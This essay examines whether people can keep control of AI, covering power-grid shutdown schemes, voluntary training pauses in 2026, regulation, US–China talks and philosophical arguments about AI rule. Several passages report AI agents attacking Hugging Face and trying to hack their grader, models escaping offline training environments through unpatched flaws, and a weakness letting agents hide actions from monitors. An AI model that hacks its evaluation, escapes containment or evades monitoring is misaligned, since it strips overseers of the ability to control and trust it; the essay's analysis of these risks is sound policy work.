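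The United States has not used its power over chip exports consistently. In April 2025 it blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, and in July it agreed to allow them. In December, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 if the government received 25% of the revenue. China also controls supplies that other countries depend on. When it began to require licences for exports of rare-earth magnets in April 2025, Ford ran short of parts and had to close a factory in Chicago for a week.

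Chip export rules control how much computing a country can add, but don't affect the chips it already has. Control over electricity can affect both. Texas's pause on grid approvals for data centres in August 2026 was limited in the same way as an export rule, since it delayed new connections without switching off anything already running. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, goes further by requiring most new customers that draw 75 megawatts or more to have equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them in an emergency.

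### Does control of electricity give control of AI?

In *Sovereignty by Design*, Okamoto, an executive at the Tokyo-area electricity distributor TEPCO Power Grid, argues that whoever supplies AI with electricity holds ultimate authority over it. Okamoto calls this "feeder sovereignty" and proposes that a public authority be able to prioritise, limit or suspend the electricity that goes to AI computing. Tamper-resistant hardware would store the rules, so that no AI system could rewrite the conditions of its own supply.

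This method is attractive because it doesn't depend on understanding the AI. An engineer can check whether a circuit is live even if a court can't tell what a model will do next. The method would also work on chips that a country imported years ago, and on a model whose developer refused to cooperate.

However, cutting the power works only on data centres that depend on a grid the authority controls. A government can't cut the power to a foreign data centre that serves its citizens, and some data centres generate their own electricity from gas, so the authority would also need control of the pipeline. Control of the switch also doesn't determine whose goals it serves. Okamoto wants human institutions to govern it transparently, but a grid company or a president could use it against a newspaper's servers as easily as against a dangerous model.

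The more serious objection is that society may need the AI. Okamoto would exempt cooling, fire suppression and physical safety systems from a shutdown, and compares this to a nuclear reactor, which stops producing power in an emergency while its cooling continues. But a country can usually do without one reactor because other power stations make up the difference. The same article lists medical triage and energy management among the tasks that societies are handing to AI, but does not exempt them. If hospitals and the grid had no other way to do that work, a minister would hesitate to shut the AI down, and anyone who wanted to defy her would know she was reluctant.

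Hospitals are already vulnerable to software failures. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers in July 2024, Jeffrey Tully and colleagues found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they could observe. This was not an AI failure. Most services recovered within hours, but a deliberate shutdown of AI might have to last much longer.

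The authority could try to cut power selectively. Suppose a data centre draws 300 megawatts, of which 6 megawatts run the models that hospitals and the grid operator use. If those models had their own machines and circuit, the authority could switch off 98% of the site and leave the models running. But cloud companies usually run many customers' work on the same machines to save money. Only software could then separate a hospital's work from an advertiser's, and Okamoto's scheme is meant to avoid relying on software.

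Okamoto would have AI computing slow down routinely when electricity is scarce and speed up when wind and solar power are plentiful, which may help with this problem. If the authority reduced the supply several times a year, hospitals would discover what they couldn't do without AI while they still had time to fix it. Regular reductions would also make the threat of shutting off the supply more credible.

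Operators would still need to know what each circuit feeds. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, operators cut power to millions of homes and businesses to keep the grid from collapsing. They also cut power to some of the equipment that supplied gas to power stations, which made the electricity shortage worse. Many gas companies had never filled in the form for registering such sites as critical.

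## Who decides how fast AI itself is developed?

Cutting the power to a data centre would stop any AI model in training there, but someone first has to decide to stop it. In the autumn of 2026, company executives made such decisions voluntarily. OpenAI halted the training of its most capable models for 11 days starting in September, and Anthropic postponed training its next one from November until January.

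Controlling the pace of AI development would require all three parts of human sovereignty. A people would have to agree on how fast it wants AI to advance, make a rule that binds developers who disagree, and have enough control over chips, electricity and staff to enforce the rule.

### Calls to slow down, and replies

In March 2026 a coalition of American campaigners published the Pro-Human AI Declaration. It opposed building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every field) until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public clearly supported it. In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

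The phrase appeared again in September in Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weaker ones available then. He says he changed his mind because AI now does much more of the work of building its successors, and because of an incident in July. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to, and tried to hack the software that was grading them. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside every leading company, common limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian states.

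OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in early November that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence", and that this requirement should ultimately constrain progress (The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*). On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people (OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*). Altman added that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should be.

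President Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is his administration's name for AI.) The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI developers, argued in 2023 that slowing AI development would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Amodei also takes this argument seriously, as his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then develop advanced AI first.

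Others think Amodei doesn't go nearly far enough. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example also makes its rivals race. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, suspects a commercial motive, since rules that slow frontier development would also protect the companies already leading it. There could be such a motive even if the danger is real.

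### What the public says

Polls suggest that most Americans would accept slower progress in exchange for safety, but the answer depends on the question.

- Gallup, working with a think tank in spring 2025, asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed.
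- The Pew Research Center asked in 2024 whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating the use of AI or not far enough. 58% said not far enough and 21% said too far.
- The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, found in autumn 2025 that 64% wanted superhuman AI either never developed or not developed until somebody had proved it safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it as fast as possible.

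Gallup's question comes closest to offering a real choice about pace, because it includes a downside. But some people might have answered differently if it had mentioned that cures could come later or that China could take the lead. Pew asked about the use of AI rather than its development. All three surveys predate the Hugging Face attack, and none measures how many people care enough about the subject to change their vote, which a member of Congress would want to know.

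### Turning "slower" into a rule

A public that wanted slower progress would still have to say slower by what measure. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ, alongside other tests (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th word that actually comes next in a passage of *N* words, then

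perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. OpenAI would set a series of thresholds, and a developer could pass each only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. The first would depend mainly on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing.

An outsider could check a model's perplexity score fairly easily, provided that everybody used the same text and the models had not seen it in training. The score is much less useful for comparing models with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were already worse at predicting the next word than small language models that could do very little else. So a perplexity limit could slow the step from one model to the next, but voters couldn't use it to judge how much smarter than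 them a model was.

Amodei instead proposes that a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve the next generation. A regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). During those 14 days, it may still use the model for safety and security research.

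How much the wait would slow development depends on how long each generation already takes. If a generation takes 180 days before the wait is added, a 14-day wait reduces the number of generations from about 2.0 a year to 1.9, and a 90-day wait reduces it to about 1.4. If AI has cut the cycle to 10 days, a 14-day wait reduces the number from about 36 a year to about 15, and a 90-day wait reduces it to fewer than four. The rule would therefore have little effect at first but a large one if AI began improving itself quickly, which is the case Amodei worries about.

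### Who was bound

The measures in place by the end of 2026 differ mainly in whether anyone but the developer can enforce them.

| Measure | Who decided | Who is bound | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause, 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | OpenAI, for as long as it chose | No penalty |
| Anthropic's delay, November to January | Anthropic | Anthropic, for as long as it chooses | No penalty |
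| White House Accord, 29 September | President Trump and six companies | The six companies, voluntarily | No legal penalty |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI models | The European Parliament and member states | Developers that offer such models in the EU | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal of the model |
| California's SB 53 | The state legislature and governor | Developers of the most heavily trained models | Up to $1 million per violation |
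| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Nobody so far | None |

OpenAI paused training of its frontier models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company then built offline training environments and had its strongest models try to break out of them. The models found previously unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

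OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it had happened. A day earlier, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses found in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified this. OpenAI alone decided when to stop, which repairs were enough and when to start again, though it deserves some credit for stopping and for publishing what its agents did.

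Anthropic has delayed its next AI model to January to give itself time to protect its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and to improve the model's alignment. The delay did not follow an incident, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic will judge for itself in January whether it is ready, and says it will wait longer if it isn't.

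The White House Accord covers more companies, but its terms fall short of a pause. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor, and give a board committee oversight of this work. None of these commitments limits how fast the companies may develop AI. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The accord is also voluntary, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

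Each company can pick its own auditor, because the government appoints none and the US AI accord sets no common testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). The accord allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026)).

The EU's rules are the strongest in the table. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models, fine the developers, and as a last resort restrict or withdraw a model. The rules also cover training to some extent, since a developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a computing threshold. But the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model only in the European market. A company could keep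 training the same model in Texas and sell it elsewhere, although few companies would readily give up European sales.

American states have chosen to require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January, makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Neither law lets an official stop a training run. A fine of $1 million is tiny for companies of this size, so the publicity probably matters more to them than the money.

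Even these laws might not last. The White House has proposed that Congress override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a database entry with a machine-written summary that no editor had yet checked. Amodei instead wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

### Who could stop a training run?

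A company's chief executive can stop a training run within minutes. The board can order one to stop, but it may not be able to enforce the order. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had full legal authority over the company, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff turned out to have more control than the board. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

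The data centre's owner and its electricity supplier can also stop a training run, though the maker of the chips already installed there cannot. But cutting the power mostly causes delay, because developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. A company that lost its electricity would lose the work since the last copy and could continue in another data centre if it had one. Ending a run for good requires someone who can give the company an order that it will obey everywhere.

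In the United States, Congress could pass a law giving the government the power to halt AI training. It is much less clear whether the president could order a halt without one. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during a war, and an order to halt training would probably meet the same objection. In 2023, President Biden used an existing statute to order developers to report their largest training runs, but this requirement did not empower the government to stop them, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

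Amodei now proposes giving regulators the missing power to block a company from training a model, or from using it internally, if the risks are unacceptable. Embedded evaluators would help regulators identify such risks in time. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators station inside banks. The comparison holds only if a regulator can act on the evaluators' findings, because a bank supervisor reports to someone who can close the bank. METR can tell OpenAI and the public what it has found, but it cannot make anyone act.

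### A private decision, or a public one?

This record can be read as a few companies making a choice that belongs to the public. OpenAI seemed to accept this in 2023, when its leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems", but admitted that they didn't know how to arrange this. OpenAI then gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with public input, mainly on how its models should behave. More than three years later, Altman again says that society will have to decide, while OpenAI proposes the measure, holds the data and chooses how much of it to publish.

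The companies can't easily blame the public for the pace either. The Tribune cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after their leaders had called for slowing down. The companies reply that competition leaves them little choice. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals keep to similar standards. This is a reasonable argument for a common rule, but the same competitive pressure is why nobody should expect the companies to create one by themselves.

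The other reading is that elected governments have considered the question and chosen not to restrain developers. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order on AI, and Trump repealed it after winning the election. That same year, California's elected governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and allowed the state to sue them. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which shows that politicians can also protect their power to act when they want to. On this reading, a people that decides to let companies go fast is exercising its sovereignty as much as if it had stopped them. The executives are also asking for rules, which would be odd if they had taken the decision away from the state.

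This second reading describes the legal position in the United States well. Congress can still legislate, and its laws can apply to the companies, their staff and many of their data centres. But there are two reasons to hesitate before calling the result a public choice.

Voters elect a president for many reasons, and the pace of AI was a minor issue in 2024. Since then the industry has spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light national rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen's firm and Brockman, who later co-wrote OpenAI's statement on keeping people in control. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group on the opposing side. Lobbying is legal and every industry does it, but it makes it harder to conclude that the gap between the polls and the policy reflects the public's considered judgment.

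The other reason, which draws on Chin and colleagues' point about foregone conclusions, is that a government that lets the companies do what they would have done anyway hasn't shown that it could stop them. Congress probably could stop them today if it agreed on an order, since the country could manage without next year's model. Such an order would be harder to give once hospitals, tax offices and the army relied on each new model to fix the faults in the last one.

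### Why one country can't decide for everyone

The US government has legal power over most of the leading AI developers, so its choices about the pace of development affect everybody. But Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and people in countries such as Kenya or Brazil have no vote on those choices. A state's laws bind people within its jurisdiction, so the United States can't order a Chinese company to stop. Its export rules on chips give it more reach than most states have, but they can only make progress abroad more expensive.

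The United States is limited in what it can achieve by pausing AI development alone. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. If this is right, an American pause of six weeks would leave American models ahead. A pause of two years could put Chinese developers in front, unless they also slowed down or turned out to depend on copying American work. Chinese leaders would also risk losing ground by pausing alone, but because they start from behind, they have less to give up by agreeing to a joint limit. Each country would want proof that the other had stopped, and a training run is much easier to hide than a missile test.

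In September the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It is unclear whether it has met. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun. He said it would include a channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and he expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release (quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik). Trump and President Xi Jinping then discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue.

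According to Bessent, the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. The Chinese state news agency gave a vaguer account, in which Xi proposed working together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). No written statement from the talks included the agreement, so nobody could point to a text to show that one side had broken it. The agreement also covers only military use of AI, which leaves both countries free to develop it as fast as they like.

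A treaty on the pace of AI development would bind only the states that joined it. A UN Security Council resolution comes closest to binding every country. Altman told the Council in September that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it would remain under human control. In 2004 the Council required all states to outlaw helping terrorists and other private groups to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could in principle do the same for training runs above a certain size, but the United States and China can each veto the resolution.

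## Is human rule worth keeping if AI would govern better?

People who call for human control of AI assume that human rule is worth keeping, but human governments often handle important matters badly. If an AI system could do better, keeping it out of power would leave people poorer, less healthy and perhaps less safe from war. Anyone who defends human rule needs to explain what makes up for these losses.

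### The case for guardians

Plato argued in the *Republic* that ruling is a skill, like steering a ship, and that most people neither have it nor recognise those who do. He wanted to give power to guardians who would train for decades and own no property. In *On Democracy* (1998), the political scientist Robert Dahl rejects guardianship but states the case for it generously. Guardians could accept that everybody's interests count equally, and claim only to know better how to serve them. People already trust doctors and pilots with their lives, parents decide for their children, and most adults regret some of their own choices.

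Philosophers call rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy". Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), sets out the argument for it in four steps:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produced them.
2. Some people are better than the rest at identifying the good decisions.
3. Decisions are therefore more likely to be legitimate if those people make them.
4. So those people should have most or all of the authority.

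Human elites tend to fail at the second step. Economists, generals and priests have all governed, and none of these groups has been reliably wise. A sufficiently capable AI might be. John Stuart Mill thought a good despot would need correct information about every branch of government in every district, and that no king had enough time to use it. An AI system running in a million copies would have enough time, and it would have no relatives to favor when filling jobs.

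AI might also govern more fairly. Danaher reports Tal Zarsky's argument that automated decisions can protect minorities from officials' prejudices, and that some of the unease about automation may come from a majority that benefits from those prejudices. Danaher doesn't fully endorse this, and the Dutch risk model, which counted foreign nationality against people, is a good reason not to. But bias is often easier to correct in software than in an official.

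Nearly five million children under five die each year, mostly from causes that doctors know how to prevent or treat. If an AI government prevented a tenth of those deaths, it would save almost half a million lives a year.

### Choosing between goods

Dahl replies that governing takes more than technical knowledge. Preserving a wilderness may put miners and timber workers out of work, and no science can determine how many jobs a forest is worth. Rulers also have to resist the temptations of power. And somebody has to choose the first guardians and their successors, and dismiss the bad ones. Dahl concludes that no adults are so much better qualified than others that they should have "complete and final authority" over the state.

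This argument works well against human guardians but less well against an AI. If some moral judgements are better than others, an AI might make better ones too. It could ask every miner and hiker what the forest meant to them, and predict what the region would choose after a year of discussion. But being able to predict people's decisions wouldn't give it the right to make them, just as a man who knows exactly how his wife would vote has no right to fill in her ballot.

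Lord Acton's warning that power corrupts, which Dahl quotes, is about people. An AI might not want luxury, but its training could have given it aims that nobody intended or that suited its developer. The problem of who chooses the guardians is harder to avoid. A company or a government would probably make that choice, and whoever set the AI's aims would have more influence than any voter has ever had.

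Shaveko objects in *The democracy and substantive justice* that some people inevitably have more of the virtues and skills that governing requires. Dahl could accept this, because he denies only that the difference is large enough to justify handing everything over to them. The difference between humans and a superintelligent AI might be large enough, so Rost thinks the case against guardianship would have to rest on other arguments.

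### What makes you boss?

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He adds in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that knowing what to do can't by itself justify forcing others to obey.

David Estlund thinks political power needs a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept. Giving college graduates extra votes would fail this test even if graduates voted more wisely, because a reasonable person might suspect them of some unmeasured bias. People could suspect the same of an AI that one company had trained, however well it did in tests.

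The economist Bryan Caplan replied to Estlund in *The Circularity of General Acceptability* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" seems a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also found Estlund's test close to circular, and the test does depend heavily on whose objections count as reasonable.

Quong (2010), in *The distribution of authority*, argues that rule by experts involves no more authority than democracy does. A citizen who loses a vote still has to obey the law he opposed, just as he would under experts. Quong claims that Estlund assumes without argument that an equal division of power needs less justification than an unequal one, and tries to supply the argument himself.

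So Estlund's objection depends on a belief in political equality. Many people hold that belief, but they might not think it worth half a million children's lives a year. The objection does show that a right to rule requires something besides competence, such as consent. A surgeon, for example, needs a patient's consent even when she is right that the patient needs an operation.

### The kind master

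Philip Pettit's argument would apply even if people had once consented. He belongs to the republican tradition and defines freedom as not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard example of slaves whose well-meaning master mostly leaves them alone but could start whipping them tomorrow. If freedom only meant that nobody interfered, they would be fairly free, which many people find absurd.

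Everyone would be in a similar position under an AI that nobody could overrule. When human institutions dominate people, Pettit's remedy is to reform them, for example with closer oversight or new officials. Rost points out that reform wouldn't help if the domination came from the gap in ability between the AI and humans, because the overseers still couldn't contest what the AI did.

The example of the master is persuasive partly because real masters have moods. If an AI really would stay benevolent in every situation, it would never abuse its power, and some people will feel that nothing is then missing. This objection weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because Pettit would reply that the problem is having to rely on the AI's good character.

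The philosopher Thomas Simpson made the other objection in 2017. He argued that almost any group of citizens could crush one of its members if enough of the others agreed, so if the mere capacity to interfere makes people unfree, nobody has ever been free. Republican theorists answer that power doesn't dominate people who share control of it equally. On that answer, whether an AI dominates citizens depends on whether they control it, not only on how powerful it is.

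### A people with nothing to decide

Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), assumes for the sake of argument that a despot governs perfectly. One man of "superhuman mental activity" would then manage a passive people. Mill thinks few people try to understand public affairs unless their thinking might have some effect. Their sympathies would also shrink, because people come to care about their country by doing things for it. He concludes that a good despot does more harm than a bad one in a fairly advanced country, and argues that the mild rule of Augustus left the Romans too tame to resist Tiberius.

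Mill also considers a despot who allows a free press and local councils but keeps the final say. When the public eventually disagreed with him, he would have to either give way and become a constitutional king, or suppress the people he had encouraged to think. A benevolent AI would face the same choice. It could educate people superbly, but Mill thought any education worth having makes people want to run their own affairs.

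Mill's evidence is poor. His contrast between the energy of free Greeks and Romans and the stagnation of "Oriental" peoples reflects prejudice. He also worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which ruled much of India without asking Indians. Chiu and Taylor, in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot*, explain that he sometimes supported an enlightened despot who would prepare a people for democracy. Someone might defend AI rule on the same grounds, as a way to prepare people to govern themselves. But the AI would decide when they were ready, and it could delay self-government as Britain did in India.

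Some modern evidence suggests that taking part in public decisions changes people. John Gastil and colleagues reported in 2002 that, in one Washington State county, people who served on a criminal jury that reached a verdict were more likely to vote afterwards than jurors who were dismissed or served only as alternates. The effect was small and limited to voting. It also suggests that people could get much of the benefit from juries, schools and town councils, even if an AI made the largest decisions. Mill's argument is therefore stronger against an AI that runs everything than against one that runs a few things.

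### Rule that nobody can follow

Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do in public decision-making. Such a system can arise without a machine seizing power. He argues that a legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing both participation and understanding.

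Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space, so very different products end up side by side. The workers know that this saves room, but they can't find anything unless the system directs them. That is harmless in a warehouse, but when a tax office uses a system to pick out likely evaders, Danaher thinks people need to know more than its purpose. They must be able to examine and dispute the factors it uses, though not every detail. Trade secrets often prevent this, as do machine-learning systems whose makers can't explain the results, and programs that interact with dozens of others.

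Rost distinguishes between reasoning that is hidden from people and reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, although its developer kept the method secret. A law could have required the developer to disclose the method, but if an AI governed well because it thought in ways no human mind could follow, no law could make its reasoning understandable.

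Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies to Danaher that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads rulers to breach their obligations to the public. Algorithms don't seem to have such obligations, so standards for human government may not apply to them. This argument is only partly convincing, because a ministry that uses an algorithm owes the public an explanation even though the algorithm itself does not. If an AI ruled without any ministry behind it, we would need a new standard, since Volkov is right that we can't simply reuse the one for human government.

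People might also judge an AI by its results. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. Citizens can roughly judge a central bank this way, because they can see the inflation rate. Rost warns that a much more capable AI could influence the figures people use to judge it. Danaher thinks results and procedures both matter, so a large enough improvement in government could outweigh some loss of understanding.

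### A benevolent AI with an off switch

Suppose people somehow knew that an AI was reliably benevolent. How much of each argument survives depends on whether they could also remove it.

| Argument | If nobody can remove the AI | If people can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Dahl: moral trade-offs | Holds where several choices are reasonable | Mostly answered, because people can reject its choices |
| Dahl: choosing and removing guardians | A bad choice of aims would be permanent | Answered |
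| Estlund: no right to rule | Holds | Mostly answered, if people voted for the arrangement |
| Pettit: the kind master | Holds | Answered, if they could remove it in practice |
| Mill: people develop by governing | Holds | Holds |
| Danaher: taking part and understanding | Holds | Holds in part, because people must understand enough to know when to remove it |

Only Mill's argument is unaffected by an off switch. But if people really can remove the AI, they have kept their sovereignty. They have delegated the work of governing, as a monarch might to a very able minister, and can take it back without the AI's permission. A serious case against human sovereignty therefore has to be a case for an AI that people can't remove.

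There is something to be said for one. Voters might dismiss an excellent AI because it had raised fuel taxes. Let *G* be what people would gain by protecting a benevolent AI from such mistakes, *L* what they would lose if an AI they couldn't remove turned out not to be benevolent, and *p* the probability that it is benevolent. Giving up the off switch is worthwhile only if

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

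*G* is probably small, since an AI that people could remove would already provide most of the benefits. If *L* were a hundred times as large as *G*, people would have to be more than 99% sure. Nobody knows how to be that sure of an AI system's aims, especially if the system understands its testers better than they understand it.

The calculation also assumes that people could manage without the AI, or they would hardly ever dare to use the off switch.

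### Did people ever have control?

Chin and colleagues cite an objection from Lee (2021) that people can't lose control because they never had it. Krasner's history of states that were much less sovereign than they claimed gives the objection some support. But partial control can still matter a great deal. Grant Miller (2008) compared American states that gave women the vote in different years. Legislators already knew that children were dying, but after women gained the vote, local spending on public health rose by about 35% within a year, and child mortality fell by 8 to 15%.

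The objection is much stronger for people who have never had much influence. Someone whose government ignores her and whose wages depend on foreign markets may reasonably ask what AI could take from her. The main thing she could lose is the chance to gain a say later, as those American women did.

### Which people?

The term "human control" can also make the rule of some people over others sound better than it is. Dahl's examples of people who were nominally free but had no effective democratic rights include Black people in the American South until the 1960s and in South Africa until the 1990s. Both places were under human control. A Black South African in 1980 might well have preferred an impartial AI to his government, and would have had no reason to care that the government was human.

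He would have been right about the comparison, but he couldn't have chosen the AI, which in 1980 would have belonged to the apartheid government. Danaher discusses a similar worry, that a small group of designers might be behind any algorithmic system, and replies that rule by such a group would be illegitimate too. South Africans fought for the vote and won it in 1994. The objection is a good reason to ask which humans a politician or company means when promising human control. But it gives excluded people more reason to demand a share of power than to want everyone else to lose theirs.

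### Should AI inherit the future?

Control can be wrong even when everyone has a share of it. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem*, points out that we admire self-control but condemn control over other people. If an AI system is an extension of the people who use it, controlling it is a kind of self-control, which may be good in itself. By this reasoning, a hospital that loses control of its AI has failed to control its own conduct, and a people that governs its own tax system is governing itself.

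If an AI were a person, however, it might be wrong to control it and unsafe not to. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever have humanlike minds. He worries more about what complete control of a humanlike robot would symbolise, and advises against building such robots without a strong reason. In a reply mentioned by Chin and colleagues, Vacek (2023) thinks limited but considerable control over AI is desirable.

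Some people go further and argue that AI should succeed humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in 1988, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, said in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession rather than resist it. The philosopher Derek Shiller made the case most explicitly in 2017, arguing that if we could create artificial beings whose lives would be much better than ours, we should arrange our own extinction so that the planet's resources could go to them.

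Shiller's conclusion depends on whether AI systems can have experiences, which nobody knows how to test. If they can't, nobody would enjoy the better world. He also treats the happiness of beings who don't yet exist as a reason to end the lives or families of existing people, which many philosophers reject. Even if he were right, a few developers would have no authority to decide for everyone else.

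AI systems that could suffer might deserve protection without being entitled to govern. Sharing power with them would also raise a problem that human newcomers don't, because AI systems can be copied quickly. Dahl would include nearly every adult subject to the laws in the electorate. If that rule covered AI persons, somebody could outnumber a country's 50 million human voters within a day by making 60 million copies of one system.

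### Advice, and rule within limits

One compromise is to use AI for advice and leave decisions to people. Dahl quotes an old saying that experts should be "on tap, not on top". The court in *Loomis* similarly allowed COMPAS to inform a sentence but not determine it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) would let AI summarise what a population thinks, provided people use the summary to understand themselves and never treat it as binding. It warns that a superintelligence's advice could become binding in practice without any change in the law, because nobody would feel qualified to reject it.

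Somebody also has to choose the adviser's values. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines the claim that experts would dominate everyone else if they alone made that choice. Defending the claim requires showing that an AI's values can coerce people, that this coercion would be unjustified, that choosing the values democratically would justify it, and that leaving the choice to experts could not. Whether an AI's values can coerce people depends on what the AI does. A chatbot that refuses to write a speech hardly coerces anyone who can use a different chatbot, but a system that decides benefit claims can leave a family unable to pay rent.

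Another compromise is to have people set the goals and AI carry them out faithfully. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) objects that even an elected government should face some resistance from officials and judges, and that a perfectly obedient AI would offer none.

Rost (2026) examines a third possibility, in which a superintelligent AI has real authority over one defined task, such as checking whether countries keep a treaty. Human institutions would keep all other powers, could suspend or replace the AI, and would have to renew its mandate regularly. Rost evaluates this arrangement without recommending it, and assumes the AI at least tries to do its job.

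Even so, Rost finds serious failures on four of his six tests. Better design might fix two of them. Several AI systems could check each other, so that one failure wouldn't bring down the whole system, and independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the mandate. The other two are Pettit's problem of domination and the problem of justifying decisions that nobody can understand, which Rost thinks need new political theory. One could object that an AI ruler was bound to fail tests taken from democratic theory. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions such as central banks, but this only partly answers the objection, since people run all of those institutions.

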